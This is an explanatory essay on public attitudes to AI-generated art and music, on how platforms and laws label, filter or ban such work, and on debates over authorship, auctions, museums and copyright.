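Americans' general opinion of AI worsened in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. The share who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It then stayed about the same, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

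More recent polls suggest a second decline. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in 2026. Interest in AI music also fell. Luminate, which sells data to the entertainment industry, found that by autumn 2025, 44% of Americans were less interested in music if AI had helped to make it and 24% were more interested, a net interest of −20 (*Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music*, 2026). Net interest had been −13 in May, according to The Public's Radio's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. WRVO's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) adds that the decline was especially steep among young listeners.

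Opinion shows less sign of hardening outside the United States. In the eight countries Deezer surveyed, support for labelling AI songs and fears for musicians' livelihoods barely changed between 2025 and 2026. More people want AI songs kept out of the main charts and fewer would try one, but fewer also want to filter them out, which would be odd if listeners were turning against the music. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* similarly reports that opinions of AI in 32 countries are changing more slowly than the technology.

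Greater use has not made people friendlier to AI music overall. The share of Deezer's respondents who use AI at least weekly rose from 36% to 49% in a year, while respondents' views of AI in music stayed the same or became slightly more negative. Ipsos reports averages and did not follow the same individuals, so regular users may be coming to like it more while other people turn against it. Deezer's survey has also run only twice, so the 17-point fall in the United States could be the start of a lasting change or a reaction to the news that autumn.

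## 2026: labels, filters and bans

Most people tell pollsters they want labels on AI-generated work, and by the end of 2026 China and the European Union both legally required some labels. Many platforms have gone further. Some let people filter out AI work, others have stopped recommending it or paying for it, and a few ban it. They all first have to identify AI-generated work, and no available method is reliable on its own. Cutting reach and pay probably does the most to discourage mass production because it removes the incentive, but few platforms have published figures on how well their measures work.

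| Service | Response | Main way of identifying AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Informs buyers | Developers' statements |
| Spotify's AI Credits | Inform listeners | Artists' statements |
| Pinterest | Lets users see less of it | Data in the file, detection tool |
| Deezer | Labels it and stops recommending it; has promised an off switch | Detection tool |
| Spotify's AI Persona badge | Labels artists and stops recommending them | Artists' statements, staff review |
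| LinkedIn | Reduces reach | Detection systems, users' reports |
| YouTube | Refuses to pay for mass-produced videos | Review of the channel |
| Bandcamp | Bans it | Users' reports, staff review |
| English Wikipedia | Bans it from articles | Volunteers, automatic filters |

### How platforms identify AI work

Asking makers how they used AI is easy, and often only they can explain exactly what the software did. Spotify displays artists' disclosures as AI Credits, where listeners can see, for example, that AI produced a song's vocals but not its lyrics. Artists submit tens of thousands of these credits a day. They can lie, however, and Spotify admits that a song without a credit may still involve AI, partly because some distributors don't yet let artists submit one.

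A watermark is a hidden pattern that the generator itself adds. In a scheme for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the program uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before it picks each new one, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recreate the divisions and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an ordinary text of T tokens should contain about T ÷ 2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √T ÷ 2. The score is therefore:

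z = (green tokens − T ÷ 2) ÷ (√T ÷ 2)

Watermarks work poorly on short texts. A 200-token text with 140 green tokens scores 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts. A 20-token caption with the same proportion of green tokens scores only 1.8, and about one in 17 unmarked captions would score at least that high. Paraphrasing a longer text can also weaken or remove its watermark. Pictures have more room for a hidden signal. By 2025 Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames, but a picture without it could still come from another company's generator.

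Provenance data is a record attached to a file that lists the camera or software used to make it and any later edits. A cryptographic signature lets anyone check whether the record has been altered. But a screenshot doesn't copy the record, and many websites remove it when people upload a file. Most human-made pictures have no record either, so a missing record doesn't show that a picture is AI-generated.

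Detection tools look for traces of generation in the work itself, so they work without cooperation from the maker or the generator's developer. They are the only automatic method that can catch someone who lies about an unmarked file, but people can learn to evade them. In a 2023 test on scientific abstracts, software for disguising AI text cut one tool's average accuracy from 91% to 28%.

### False alarms

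Suppose a service receives 100,000 uploads a day, half of them human-made, and its detection tool wrongly flags 1% of the human work as AI-generated. That is 500 wrongly flagged uploads a day (50,000 × 0.01), or more than 180,000 a year. If the uploaders appealed every one of these flags and each appeal took five minutes to review, the service would need about 42 hours of staff time a day.

Turnitin, which sells software to schools and universities, said its AI detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of essays. Vanderbilt University turned the tool off in 2023 after calculating that a 1% error rate would have wrongly flagged 750 of the 75,000 papers it submitted in 2022.

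| Tool | Reported false-alarm rate | Wrong flags per 50,000 human works |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, for songs | Below 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 5 |
| Treblo, for its own songs | Below 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 5 |
| Turnitin, for essays | Below 1% | Fewer than 500 |
| Surfer, for web articles, in Graphite's test | 4.2% | 2,100 |

Deezer, Treblo and Turnitin measured their own products. Even if Deezer's false-positive rate were ten times what it reports, the service would wrongly flag fewer than 50 of these works a day, so detection seems easier for music than for writing.

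The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of works, as it does with listeners' playlists. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a musician with a 12-track album has about an 11% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99^12), compared with about 0.1% at Deezer's rate. This assumes that errors are random, which they may not be. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. Those tools are old now, but the result shows that a detector with a low average error rate can still have a very high one for a particular group.

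A company can usually reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more AI work. The right balance depends on the penalty. A 1% false alarm rate might be tolerable for a label that the artist can easily have removed, but not for deleting an album.

### Legal duties in the EU and China

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. A law that took effect six days earlier postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Companies that provide generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026,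 to comply.

The law requires visible labels in fewer cases. Businesses and others who use AI professionally must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a competent person has reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that a deepfake need not be intended to deceive and that its subject need only be plausibly real. A Facebook page run as a business would probably have to label its picture of a nonexistent 104-year-old, but not one of a shark in trainers. AI-generated written fiction needs no label. Films and other artistic works that contain deepfakes need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work.

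The Commission has not found any single marking technique that meets the Act's standards. Its voluntary code therefore generally requires two, such as signed data in the file and a hidden watermark, but exempts texts under 200 tokens from watermarking. About 190 organisations had signed the code by July 31. By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each company's in turn. Companies that break the law can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

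China's broader rules took effect earlier, on September 1, 2025, and require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. Companies must ensure that downloaded or exported files carry a visible label, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) says that people who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The rules also forbid tampering with labels, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Since September 1, 2026, makers of AI-generated micro-dramas have also had to display a prominent notice in every episode, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

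China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026 and that the labelling rules were one of the main causes. In September, officials announced that a campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and penalised over 49,000 accounts. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes the campaign's targets as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. The totals therefore don't measure how many people left off a label or what share of AI content in China carries one.

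### Labels and filters that users control

Steam's disclosure rule is the best-known label that a store introduced on its own, and it leaves the decision to buyers. In July 2026, the newsletter service Substack added a feature that lets readers use Pangram's tool to estimate how much of a post or comment came from AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*).

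Pinterest, where people collect pictures for ideas on decorating and fashion, started labelling AI pictures in spring 2025. That October it added a setting that reduces them in categories such as art, beauty and home decor. It identifies them from the file's metadata and with its own detection tool, and people can appeal against a wrong label. Pinterest promises only to show fewer AI pictures, which is sensible because people can easily remove the metadata.

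Deezer has promised a stricter filter for its search results before the end of 2026. It would remove fully AI-generated tracks and albums, along with the artists behind them, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). This is a good compromise between people who hate AI music and people who enjoy it, since neither group decides for the other. However, the filter would not remove songs that mix human and generated parts, and a human musician wrongly flagged as AI would be hidden from listeners who want human music.

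The artist Tega Brain built Slop Evader, a cruder filter that needs no detection tool. The browser extension, which 404 Media's *AI Slop* page covered in November 2025, limits searches to pages from before ChatGPT. It avoids nearly all AI text but also hides everything people have written since.

### Less reach and less pay

Wendel reports that Deezer removed more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer's published upload figures add up to only about 35 million (13.4 million tracks found in 2025, plus 90,000 for every day from January to August 2026), so the total may include older tracks that the tool flagged later. Deezer withholds royalties from streams it judges fraudulent, but that October it still described refusing to pay for AI tracks as a possible future step.

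Spotify bases its AI label on the artist rather than the recording. Since mid-September 2026, it has put an AI Persona badge on profiles that appear to show a photorealistic person who doesn't exist. By default, it leaves these artists' music out of recommendations, though listeners who follow them can still have it recommended. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that artists can declare an AI persona themselves and that Spotify also examines names and images. Artists can appeal.

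An invented persona is easier to judge than a recording, and the test doesn't go out of date whenever a new song generator appears. PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid-September* (2026) points out that this approach misses AI songs released under a plausible human identity or under names that don't claim to belong to a person. Spotify is also starting with artists above an undisclosed audience threshold, so the badge should catch another act like the Velvet Sundown but not someone who spreads thousands of songs across obscure accounts. To catch those accounts, Spotify relies on its spam filter and on removals. It removed more than 75 million spam tracks of all kinds, not just AI music, in the year to September 2025.

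After years of making AI posts easier to write, LinkedIn began to discourage them. It removed its writing assistant from the button for new posts, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* reports that in May 2026 the company announced measures against generic AI posts and comments, tools that automate them, and attention-seeking videos, but not against posts in which people used AI to express their own ideas.

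On July 30 LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on every post. Clicking it hides the post and helps train LinkedIn's systems, according to The Next Web's *LinkedIn now has a ‘Seems like AI slop’ button*. LinkedIn defines slop as content that may look polished but "lacks substance", according to ContentGrip's *LinkedIn says 1M users flagged “AI slop” posts in two weeks*, so a post written by a person could count as slop. LinkedIn has safeguards against groups who use the button to target someone, and it plans to notify people whose posts are flagged often.

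More than a million people used the button in the first two weeks, less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users. LinkedIn also reported that views of what it classifies as slop had fallen by 40% in a few weeks. This is the clearest result any of these platforms has announced, and it suggests that a platform can quickly reduce how much slop people see. But LinkedIn both defines slop and counts it, so the number of views it reports would also fall if its systems missed more slop. TechSpot notes that the company hasn't said whether the total amount of AI content is falling.

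YouTube's main measure is its rule against paying for repetitive videos. In July 2025 it reworded the rule to make clear that it covers mass-produced videos, such as those made from a template with little variation. The rule applies whether or not the maker used AI, and a channel can use AI heavily and still earn money if each video offers something original. YouTube judges the whole channel, so it doesn't have to prove how anyone made a particular video. Makers must separately disclose realistic AI-generated scenes.

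Small changes in reach or pay can matter a lot to people who post in bulk. The one-minute pictures in the earlier example cost five cents each and earned 43 cents on average. If the platform reduced their reach so much that the success rate fell from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, average earnings would drop to 4.3 cents and the producer would lose money. A platform that refuses to pay reduces the income from each success, though producers may still earn money elsewhere. A label that doesn't affect recommendations or pay would have a similar effect only if it changed viewers' behaviour.

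### Bans on Bandcamp and Wikipedia

In January 2026 Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music generated "wholly or in substantial part by AI". Rolling Stone UK's *Bandcamp bans any music made with AI* reports that the company wanted fans to be confident that humans had created the music they found. Bandcamp can remove a track on suspicion alone, according to The Decoder's *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music*.

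The law firm CMS thinks the ban will be hard to enforce because Bandcamp appears to rely on users' reports and manual review, and most listeners are poor at recognising AI music. Bandcamp's staff could ask a musician for the separate recordings that make up a song, but acting on suspicion alone risks the kind of mistake r/Art's moderators made with Ben Moran. Even so, a ban suits Bandcamp better than it would Spotify. Bandcamp's customers often pay to support a particular musician, so someone who hides the use of AI is misleading them about what they are buying.

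English Wikipedia's volunteers considered a ban in 2023 and thought it too harsh. Over the next two years they dealt with many chatbot-written drafts containing invented references, and in August 2025 they agreed to let editors nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion. In March 2026 they prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still use them to copy-edit their own writing or to translate from another language's Wikipedia.

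Wikipedia volunteers look for remnants of a chatbot's reply, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and for sources that don't exist or don't support the text. Since September 24, the site has also warned editors who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden data. Editors could avoid the warning by retyping the text, but any false references would remain. An encyclopedia can enforce a ban better than a music shop can, because its editors have to check claims anyway and can delete a bad article without proving who wrote it. In 2023, some experienced Wikipedians worried that the site was developing a knee-jerk resistance to change. The ban's exceptions partly address that worry, though editors still can't use an AI draft even after checking every sentence.

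### Objections to labels

Labels can put honest artists at a disadvantage, since people tend to rate the same work lower when they think AI made it. Spotify's badge gives artists a reason to conceal an invented persona, because those who declare one are certain to lose recommendations, while those who keep quiet lose them only if Spotify notices. PPC Land reports that the badge distinguishes a declared persona from a "Likely AI Persona", but this does little to make up for the lost recommendations. Spotify's AI Credits avoid the problem because the company has promised not to demote songs for disclosing AI use. Spotify could encourage artists to declare personas by penalising concealment more than disclosure.

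Incomplete labelling can also make people too confident that unlabelled work is human-made. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers rated the other false headlines as more accurate than they did when no headlines carried warnings. Labels on art may have a similar effect, though headlines are a different case. If half of 100,000 works are AI-generated and labels catch 60% of those, the remaining 70,000 include 20,000 AI works. An unlabelled work is then more likely to be human-made than it was before labelling, but viewers who take the missing label as proof will be wrong two times in seven.

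Many artists object most to labels that don't distinguish a small correction from full generation. In 2024 Meta labelled real photographs "Made with AI" when their metadata showed that photographers had used an AI editing tool, sometimes only to remove a speck. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) describes a similar range of AI use in music, from cleaning up audio to generating a whole song. Tim Sweeney, whose company Epic Games runs a rival to Steam, argued in November 2025 that AI disclosures make no sense in game stores because nearly all future games will involve AI. He has a commercial interest in criticising Steam, but a notice on every game would not help buyers choose between them.

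More specific labels largely meet this objection. Spotify's credits identify the part that AI made, and the EU's optional icons separate fully generated from modified work. So Sweeney's prediction is a better argument for changing Steam's notice than for dropping it. But specific labels take longer to read and can still be inconsistent. Pickr's *Spotify adds AI labels on suspected artists* points out that Paul McCartney and Randy Travis have both used AI on recordings but are unlikely to get the persona badge. That seems right for a badge about identity, as long as listeners don't take it as a judgment of the music.

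### Certificates of human work

Some people have given up on labelling everything AI makes and label human work instead. Since January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has let authors put a "Human Authored" mark on books they wrote themselves, even if they used AI for minor help such as spell-checking. The guild keeps a public register of the books but relies on the authors' word, and nobody can show from the finished text that a person wrote it. An author who lies breaks a licence agreement and misuses a trademark, which may deter people with a reputation to lose.

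Platforms mostly certify people rather than works. Spotify's "Verified by Spotify" badge marks an artist as a real person and covers more than 99% of the artists people actively search for. Meta introduced a free badge for verified humans on Facebook in July 2026. Both badges make impersonation harder, but a verified human can still upload a hundred generated songs. New musicians nobody searches for yet may also look suspicious without a badge, just as unlabelled AI work may pass as human when other AI work is labelled.

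The programmer Mihir Maroju responded more playfully, launching the website "Your AI Slop Bores Me" on March 2, 2026. It looks like a chatbot, but other visitors answer the questions and draw the pictures. They have 75 seconds to respond while pretending to be an AI, and they earn credits for their own requests. Users can spend an extra credit on "thinking mode", which doubles the time. Within its first month, the site had 50 million hits and about 16,000 people using it at once. Hits count page loads, not people, and many visitors probably came for the joke. But they seem to have enjoyed strangers' hasty, badly drawn answers, even though any image generator could have produced better pictures.

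## How ideas of art and artists are changing

Most people still care whether a human made a work, and there is little evidence that the public's idea of art has changed since 2022. Institutions have had to change more. Museums now collect AI-generated pictures, Christie's has held an auction of AI art, and American courts have confirmed that a machine can't be an author.

### Who counts as an artist

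The novelist and journalist Deni Ellis Béchard and the Harvard professor Gabriel Kreiman asked 150 people in the United States whether people who use AI to make art should be considered artists. They found the respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and published the results in Scientific American.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes | 13% |
| Yes, but only if they give the AI significant guidance | 42% |
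| Not sure | 13% |
| No | 31% |

55% would call at least some of these people artists. The sample is so small that chance alone could move the 42% by about eight points either way, and people who sign up for paid surveys aren't typical of the country. "Significant guidance" is also vague. One respondent may have pictured a carefully worded prompt and another months of editing, so the people in the 42% might well disagree about whether a particular person is an artist.

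The respondents were much less accepting of AI art when nobody guided the AI. Béchard and Kreiman asked them to name a favourite work, such as *The Starry Night* or *Gilmore Girls*, and imagine learning that AI had made it with no human involved. About 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings wouldn't change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more. This was a harsh test because people had to imagine losing an artist they already admired. Still, both sets of answers suggest that people accept AI more readily as an artist's tool than as the artist's replacement.

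Béchard and Kreiman suggest that some kinds of AI art may have become normal, since more than a third of their respondents found AI-generated digital art acceptable. AI-generated films, television and podcasts were the least acceptable. But they surveyed people only once, so they can't show that views have changed. In the few cases where researchers have repeated a measurement, resistance seems to have stayed the same or grown slightly. The label effect hasn't obviously shrunk since 2017, and more people in Deezer's latest survey want AI music kept out of the main charts than did a year earlier.

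### Intention, choice, result and medium

An old objection to generated art is that nobody meant anything by it. In 1982 the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined someone on a beach who finds a verse by Wordsworth in the sand, then sees a wave leave a second verse. They argued that if the sea made the marks by accident, they only look like words and aren't a poem. On this view, a chatbot's poem is also an accident, though the process that produces it is more elaborate.

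Leitch and Chen (2025) argue in *Unlimited Editions* that art is valuable because the artist's life is limited. Renoir could paint only so many pictures before he died, whereas a generator can produce pictures in his style forever, which they think makes its output worthless. This explains the price of art better than its artistic value. A collector should certainly pay less for something in endless supply, but Bach's hundredth cantata is no worse because he had already written 99 others.

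People who insist that art requires intention have the most trouble with work that a person clearly put a lot of intention into, but in which software made every mark. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 and chose about 20 for an exhibition at the Gagosian gallery. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *The New Yorker* in 2024 that art comes from making many choices and that a short prompt contains very few. He mentioned Miller as someone who had made enough. Requiring intention therefore rules out a picture made from a one-line prompt, but not all work made with a generator.

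Others hold that art lies in choosing and framing, as it did for Duchamp, so prompting can be enough. Johnny Sheridan, whose generated pictures caused a dispute in Belfast in 2026, said that making them took "far more than pressing a button". A photographer who wants generative AI to disappear agreed with him in Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing a button*, arguing that going back and forth until the picture matches an idea is a form of creativity. Leitch and Chen cite research that found a gap between casual users and experts at prompting, which suggests that prompting is a skill.

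Choosing an image doesn't by itself make someone an artist, because patrons choose too. Pope Julius II chose Michelangelo to paint the Sistine Chapel ceiling and had to be satisfied with the result, but nobody thinks the pope painted it. A user doesn't become an artist just because there is no Michelangelo to take the credit, and the people whose pictures trained the generator would say that they are rivals for it. Film directors are a better comparison. They may never touch the camera, but they get credit because they can keep correcting a shot until it is what they want. Whether prompting is more like directing or commissioning probably depends on how much the software lets the user correct.

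A few artists share credit with the software. *The A.I. an artist calls his brother questions its credit* (Schrader, 2026) describes the Costa Rican artist Allanweird, who credits a ChatGPT persona called Rocket as a partner in his "SLOP ART" movement. When Schrader questioned the chatbot, it replied that its byline could mislead people. A chatbot might easily give the opposite answer to a differently worded question, so we can't learn anything about Rocket from the reply. The point is still fair, since a byline normally names someone who can answer for the work.

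For the third of Béchard and Kreiman's respondents whose feelings wouldn't change, the result is what matters. Some said that if a work touches your soul, there is no reason to fuss about who created it. The English critic Clive Bell took a similar view in 1914, when he wrote that we need bring nothing from life to appreciate a work of art, which would include knowledge of the artist.

The view that only results matter in art doesn't fit how people treat forgeries. In 1937 the Dutch scholar Abraham Bredius announced that *The Supper at Emmaus* was a masterpiece by Vermeer, and a Rotterdam museum acquired it. After the war Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. The canvas was the same, but hardly anyone has called it a masterpiece since. Someone who cares only about results has to say that the admirers were right the first time or had never looked carefully. Either may be true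 of some of them, but most people think the admirers learned something relevant about the painting from the confession.

The last position is that generated work is a new medium and will win acceptance as photography did. Artists still feel a need to defend it. *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art* (Yavuz, October 2026) responds to a pope who has repeatedly criticised AI in connection with human creativity. Most generated pictures imitate paintings, photographs or drawings, whereas a new medium normally lets people do something they couldn't do before. This doesn't rule out a new medium, because many early photographers also imitated paintings.

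AI-generated art has a stronger claim to being a new medium when the work would make no sense without a generator. For the 2024 Whitney Biennial, Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst trained an image model on altered pictures of Herndon with enormous red hair and let the public use it to make more. They hoped that later AI models would be trained on the results and depict her inaccurately.

Defenders of these four positions disagree less often than they suggest. They would all accept Miller's prints and reject a careless picture that nobody enjoys. They disagree mainly about good pictures that took someone ten seconds to make.

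### The Christie's auction

Christie's sold the AI-generated Belamy portrait in 2018, but held its first sale devoted to AI art, *Augmented Intelligence*, from February 20 to March 5, 2025. Nearly two weeks before the sale opened, artists posted an open letter, *Cancel the Christie's AI Art Auction* (2025), which collected 6,566 signatures. They said many of the works were made with models known to be trained on copyrighted work without a licence, and that selling the works rewarded "mass theft". Karla Ortiz, an artist who is suing the makers of image generators, told Michigan Public (2025) that Christie's didn't care about artists and just wanted to make money.

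Christie's replied that the artists in the sale all had strong existing practices and were using AI to enhance them. This may be true, but it doesn't answer a complaint about training data. The letter's signers asked Christie's to cancel the whole auction, including works the complaint didn't apply to. *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000* (Brady, 2025) lists a 1966 drawing that Charles Csuri made with a mathematical curve and a 1987 drawing by Harold Cohen's AARON. The top lot, by the Turkish-American artist Refik Anadol, used satellite pictures and 1.2 million images from the International Space Station.

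The sale did less well than Brady's title implies. The total of $728,784 includes the fee that buyers pay Christie's, while the low estimate of $600,000 does not. The reported prices all fit a fee of 26%, which would put the total without fees at $578,400, slightly below the low estimate. Anadol's work brought in $277,200, or 38% of the total with fees. Six of the 34 lots found no buyer, including the one with the highest estimate and a work co-created by Robbie Barrat, whose code was used in making the Belamy portrait.

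Of those who registered for Christie's online auction of AI art, 37% were new to the company, and nearly half of the bidders were millennials or younger. The auction shows that AI art by established artists has buyers, but there were at most 28 of them, too few to show whether the wider public has come to accept AI art.

### Museums and galleries

Refik Anadol is probably the best-known artist working with AI, and museums like his work. In 2022 the Museum of Modern Art in New York filled a wall of its lobby with *Unsupervised*, a constantly moving display of images from a model he had trained on the museum's collection, and it later acquired the work. The critic Jerry Saltz called it a "glorified lava lamp". His complaint was that the work was shallow, which a critic could also say of a light show made without AI, and criticizing it as bad art more or less concedes that it is art.

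Anadol has since opened his own museum, Dataland, in Los Angeles. Foley (2026) writes in *The world's first AI art museum probably isn't what you would expect* that it aims to challenge what people think they know about AI art. May (2026) reports in *The National Portrait Gallery is hosting AI portraits* that a commission by the designer Es Devlin has also put generated pictures on the walls of the National Portrait Gallery in London.

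Photography galleries have faced more opposition. In July 2026 Belfast Exposed, a gallery in Northern Ireland, showed work by nine graduates of Ulster University. One of them, a former psychologist named Sheridan, showed *Galatea*, a series about a failed romance between a man and his robot girlfriend, and about whether AI makes misogyny worse or merely reflects it. Creative Bloq's *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* reports that critics called the pictures slop and demanded their removal, an apology and a boycott. The gallery's chief executive, Deirdre Robb, defended them as satire. On July 22 the gallery said that the views and approaches were the artists' own, and two days later it held a public discussion with two local politicians and the director of the university's photography course.

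Creative Bloq's writer compares this with four recent exhibitions that used AI just as prominently without causing a similar row. He thinks training data is a large part of the difference. Anadol's exhibition at the Guggenheim in Bilbao used a model trained on 35 million architectural images his studio had compiled, while Sheridan used a general-purpose generator trained on scraped work. Another exhibition avoided a row by treating AI as a subject to study, and a third was openly a joke in which the public overwrote a Van Gogh.

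That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Artists can compile images themselves without the makers' consent, and the Christie's sale drew a petition even though it included Anadol's space pictures. The kind of gallery also seems to matter. When the Photographers' Gallery in London posted a computer-generated series on Instagram in 2023, one photographer wrote that it went "against all the principles of photography", according to PetaPixel's *‘This is Not Photography’* (2023). Xtra's *Why is there an AI-generated image in a queer photography exhibit?* raises a similar question about the Getty Museum's first AI-generated acquisition, which re-imagines encounters between Costa Rican cowboys and young gay men in the 1970s.

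Photographers have a particular reason to object to AI-generated images, since many people take a photograph, unlike a projection in a lobby, as evidence that something was in front of a camera. Photographers also objected when a New York gallery used AI to colour a real photograph, Ansel Adams's *Moonrise, Hernandez, New Mexico*, from 1941. The Art Newspaper reports that the gallery offered the coloured version at a fair in April 2026 for $6,000 to $10,000. A gallery run by Adams's grandson sells prints of the original for more than $100,000.

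### The human author in copyright law

American copyright law does not recognize an AI system as an author. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture that he said his AI system had made on its own, and stated that the picture "lacked traditional human authorship", according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, noting that many of the law's provisions make sense only for people. For example, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and some rights pass to the author's widow or children.

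The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on March 2, 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. Because Thaler claimed no human contribution, the appeals court did not have to decide how much copyright requires.

Jason Allen, who won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, is asking a court to decide whether he can copyright the winning image. He entered at least 624 prompts in Midjourney and edited the chosen image in Photoshop. According to Romano Law, he says he spent more than 100 hours on the work. The Copyright Office offered to register his edits if he gave up any claim to the Midjourney image. He refused and sued in 2024.

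The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, and the brief argues that Midjourney produced the expression. The hours Allen spent don't count, because American copyright law doesn't reward effort alone. The brief also treats his 624 prompts as evidence of how little control he had, since nothing in the record suggests that the first 623 affected how Midjourney handled the last one.

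Allen answers that photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part. The Supreme Court approved copyright in photographs in 1884, upholding Napoleon Sarony's claim to his portrait of Oscar Wilde because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. The Copyright Office says Allen did nothing equivalent. This seems right about Midjourney in 2022, though a little harsh, because a street photographer who takes 600 pictures and keeps one doesn't control who walks past, and the office doesn't require photographers to exclude passers-by from their copyright claims.

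Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) reports that the case was still pending on May 28. Even a clear win for the government might not settle much, because the government says in its brief that the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025. Those models let people edit a picture step by step in plain English, which makes the users more like film directors than collectors.

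A newer lawsuit may be harder for the Copyright Office. Ankit Sahni took a photograph of a sunset, had AI software redraw it in the style of *The Starry Night*, and sued in May 2026 after the office refused to register the result. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) says it is unclear what Sahni would have to disclaim, since he took the photograph and chose the style. Courts elsewhere have been more willing to recognise copyright. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court did so for a picture made with Stable Diffusion, because the user's prompts and settings reflected his own choices.

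The U.S. Copyright Office registers works that combine human and AI-generated material. Its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that using AI as an aid doesn't affect copyright, but that prompts alone don't give users enough control to qualify for it with the technology then generally available. The office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025, and a year later it reported thousands of registrations for works created using AI. This is one of the few changes in the field that has been measured, though it shows what people apply to register rather than what they think art is. The office doesn't judge artistic merit, so a picture can be art even if its maker has no copyright to stop others from copying it.

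### Process and presence

People often say that audiences, surrounded by perfect pictures, are turning from the finished object to the artist, the process and live events. Some artists have made this shift. In *Responding to AI*, a 2026 exhibition at Christ Church, Oxford, several artists compared slow human labour with the speed of machines. Just before its row over Sheridan, Belfast Exposed hosted *Camera Obsolete?*, where visitors could smash old cameras or turn them into sculptures.

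These examples show what artists and curators find interesting, which is different from what audiences want. Attendance is better evidence of audience demand. Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter, reported 98 million concertgoers in 2019, 145 million in 2023 and 151 million in 2024, but nearly all of that growth came before song generators were widely used. American vinyl sales had also been growing since about 2006. People may value live music and physical objects more because of AI, but interest in both was already growing for other reasons.

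Better evidence supports the weaker claim that knowing about the process changes how people judge a work. For instance, viewers were less biased against computer art after watching a robot make it. Many illustrators now post recordings of themselves drawing, partly to prove that they made the work. But Paints-Undo, a free program released in 2024, can turn a finished picture into a plausible video of someone drawing it. If such fakes become common, a recording will prove little, and drawing in front of people will be more convincing.

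### Whether AI makes works more alike

If many people get their ideas from the same few models, their work could become more alike even as each piece improves. Researchers have tested this mainly with writing. They usually turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that software calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

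similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0. A higher score means the texts are more alike in meaning, even if they share few words.

In an experiment Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or for up to five. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated stories 8.1% higher for novelty when the writers could get up to five ideas than when they worked alone, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories by writers who could get AI ideas were more similar to one another.

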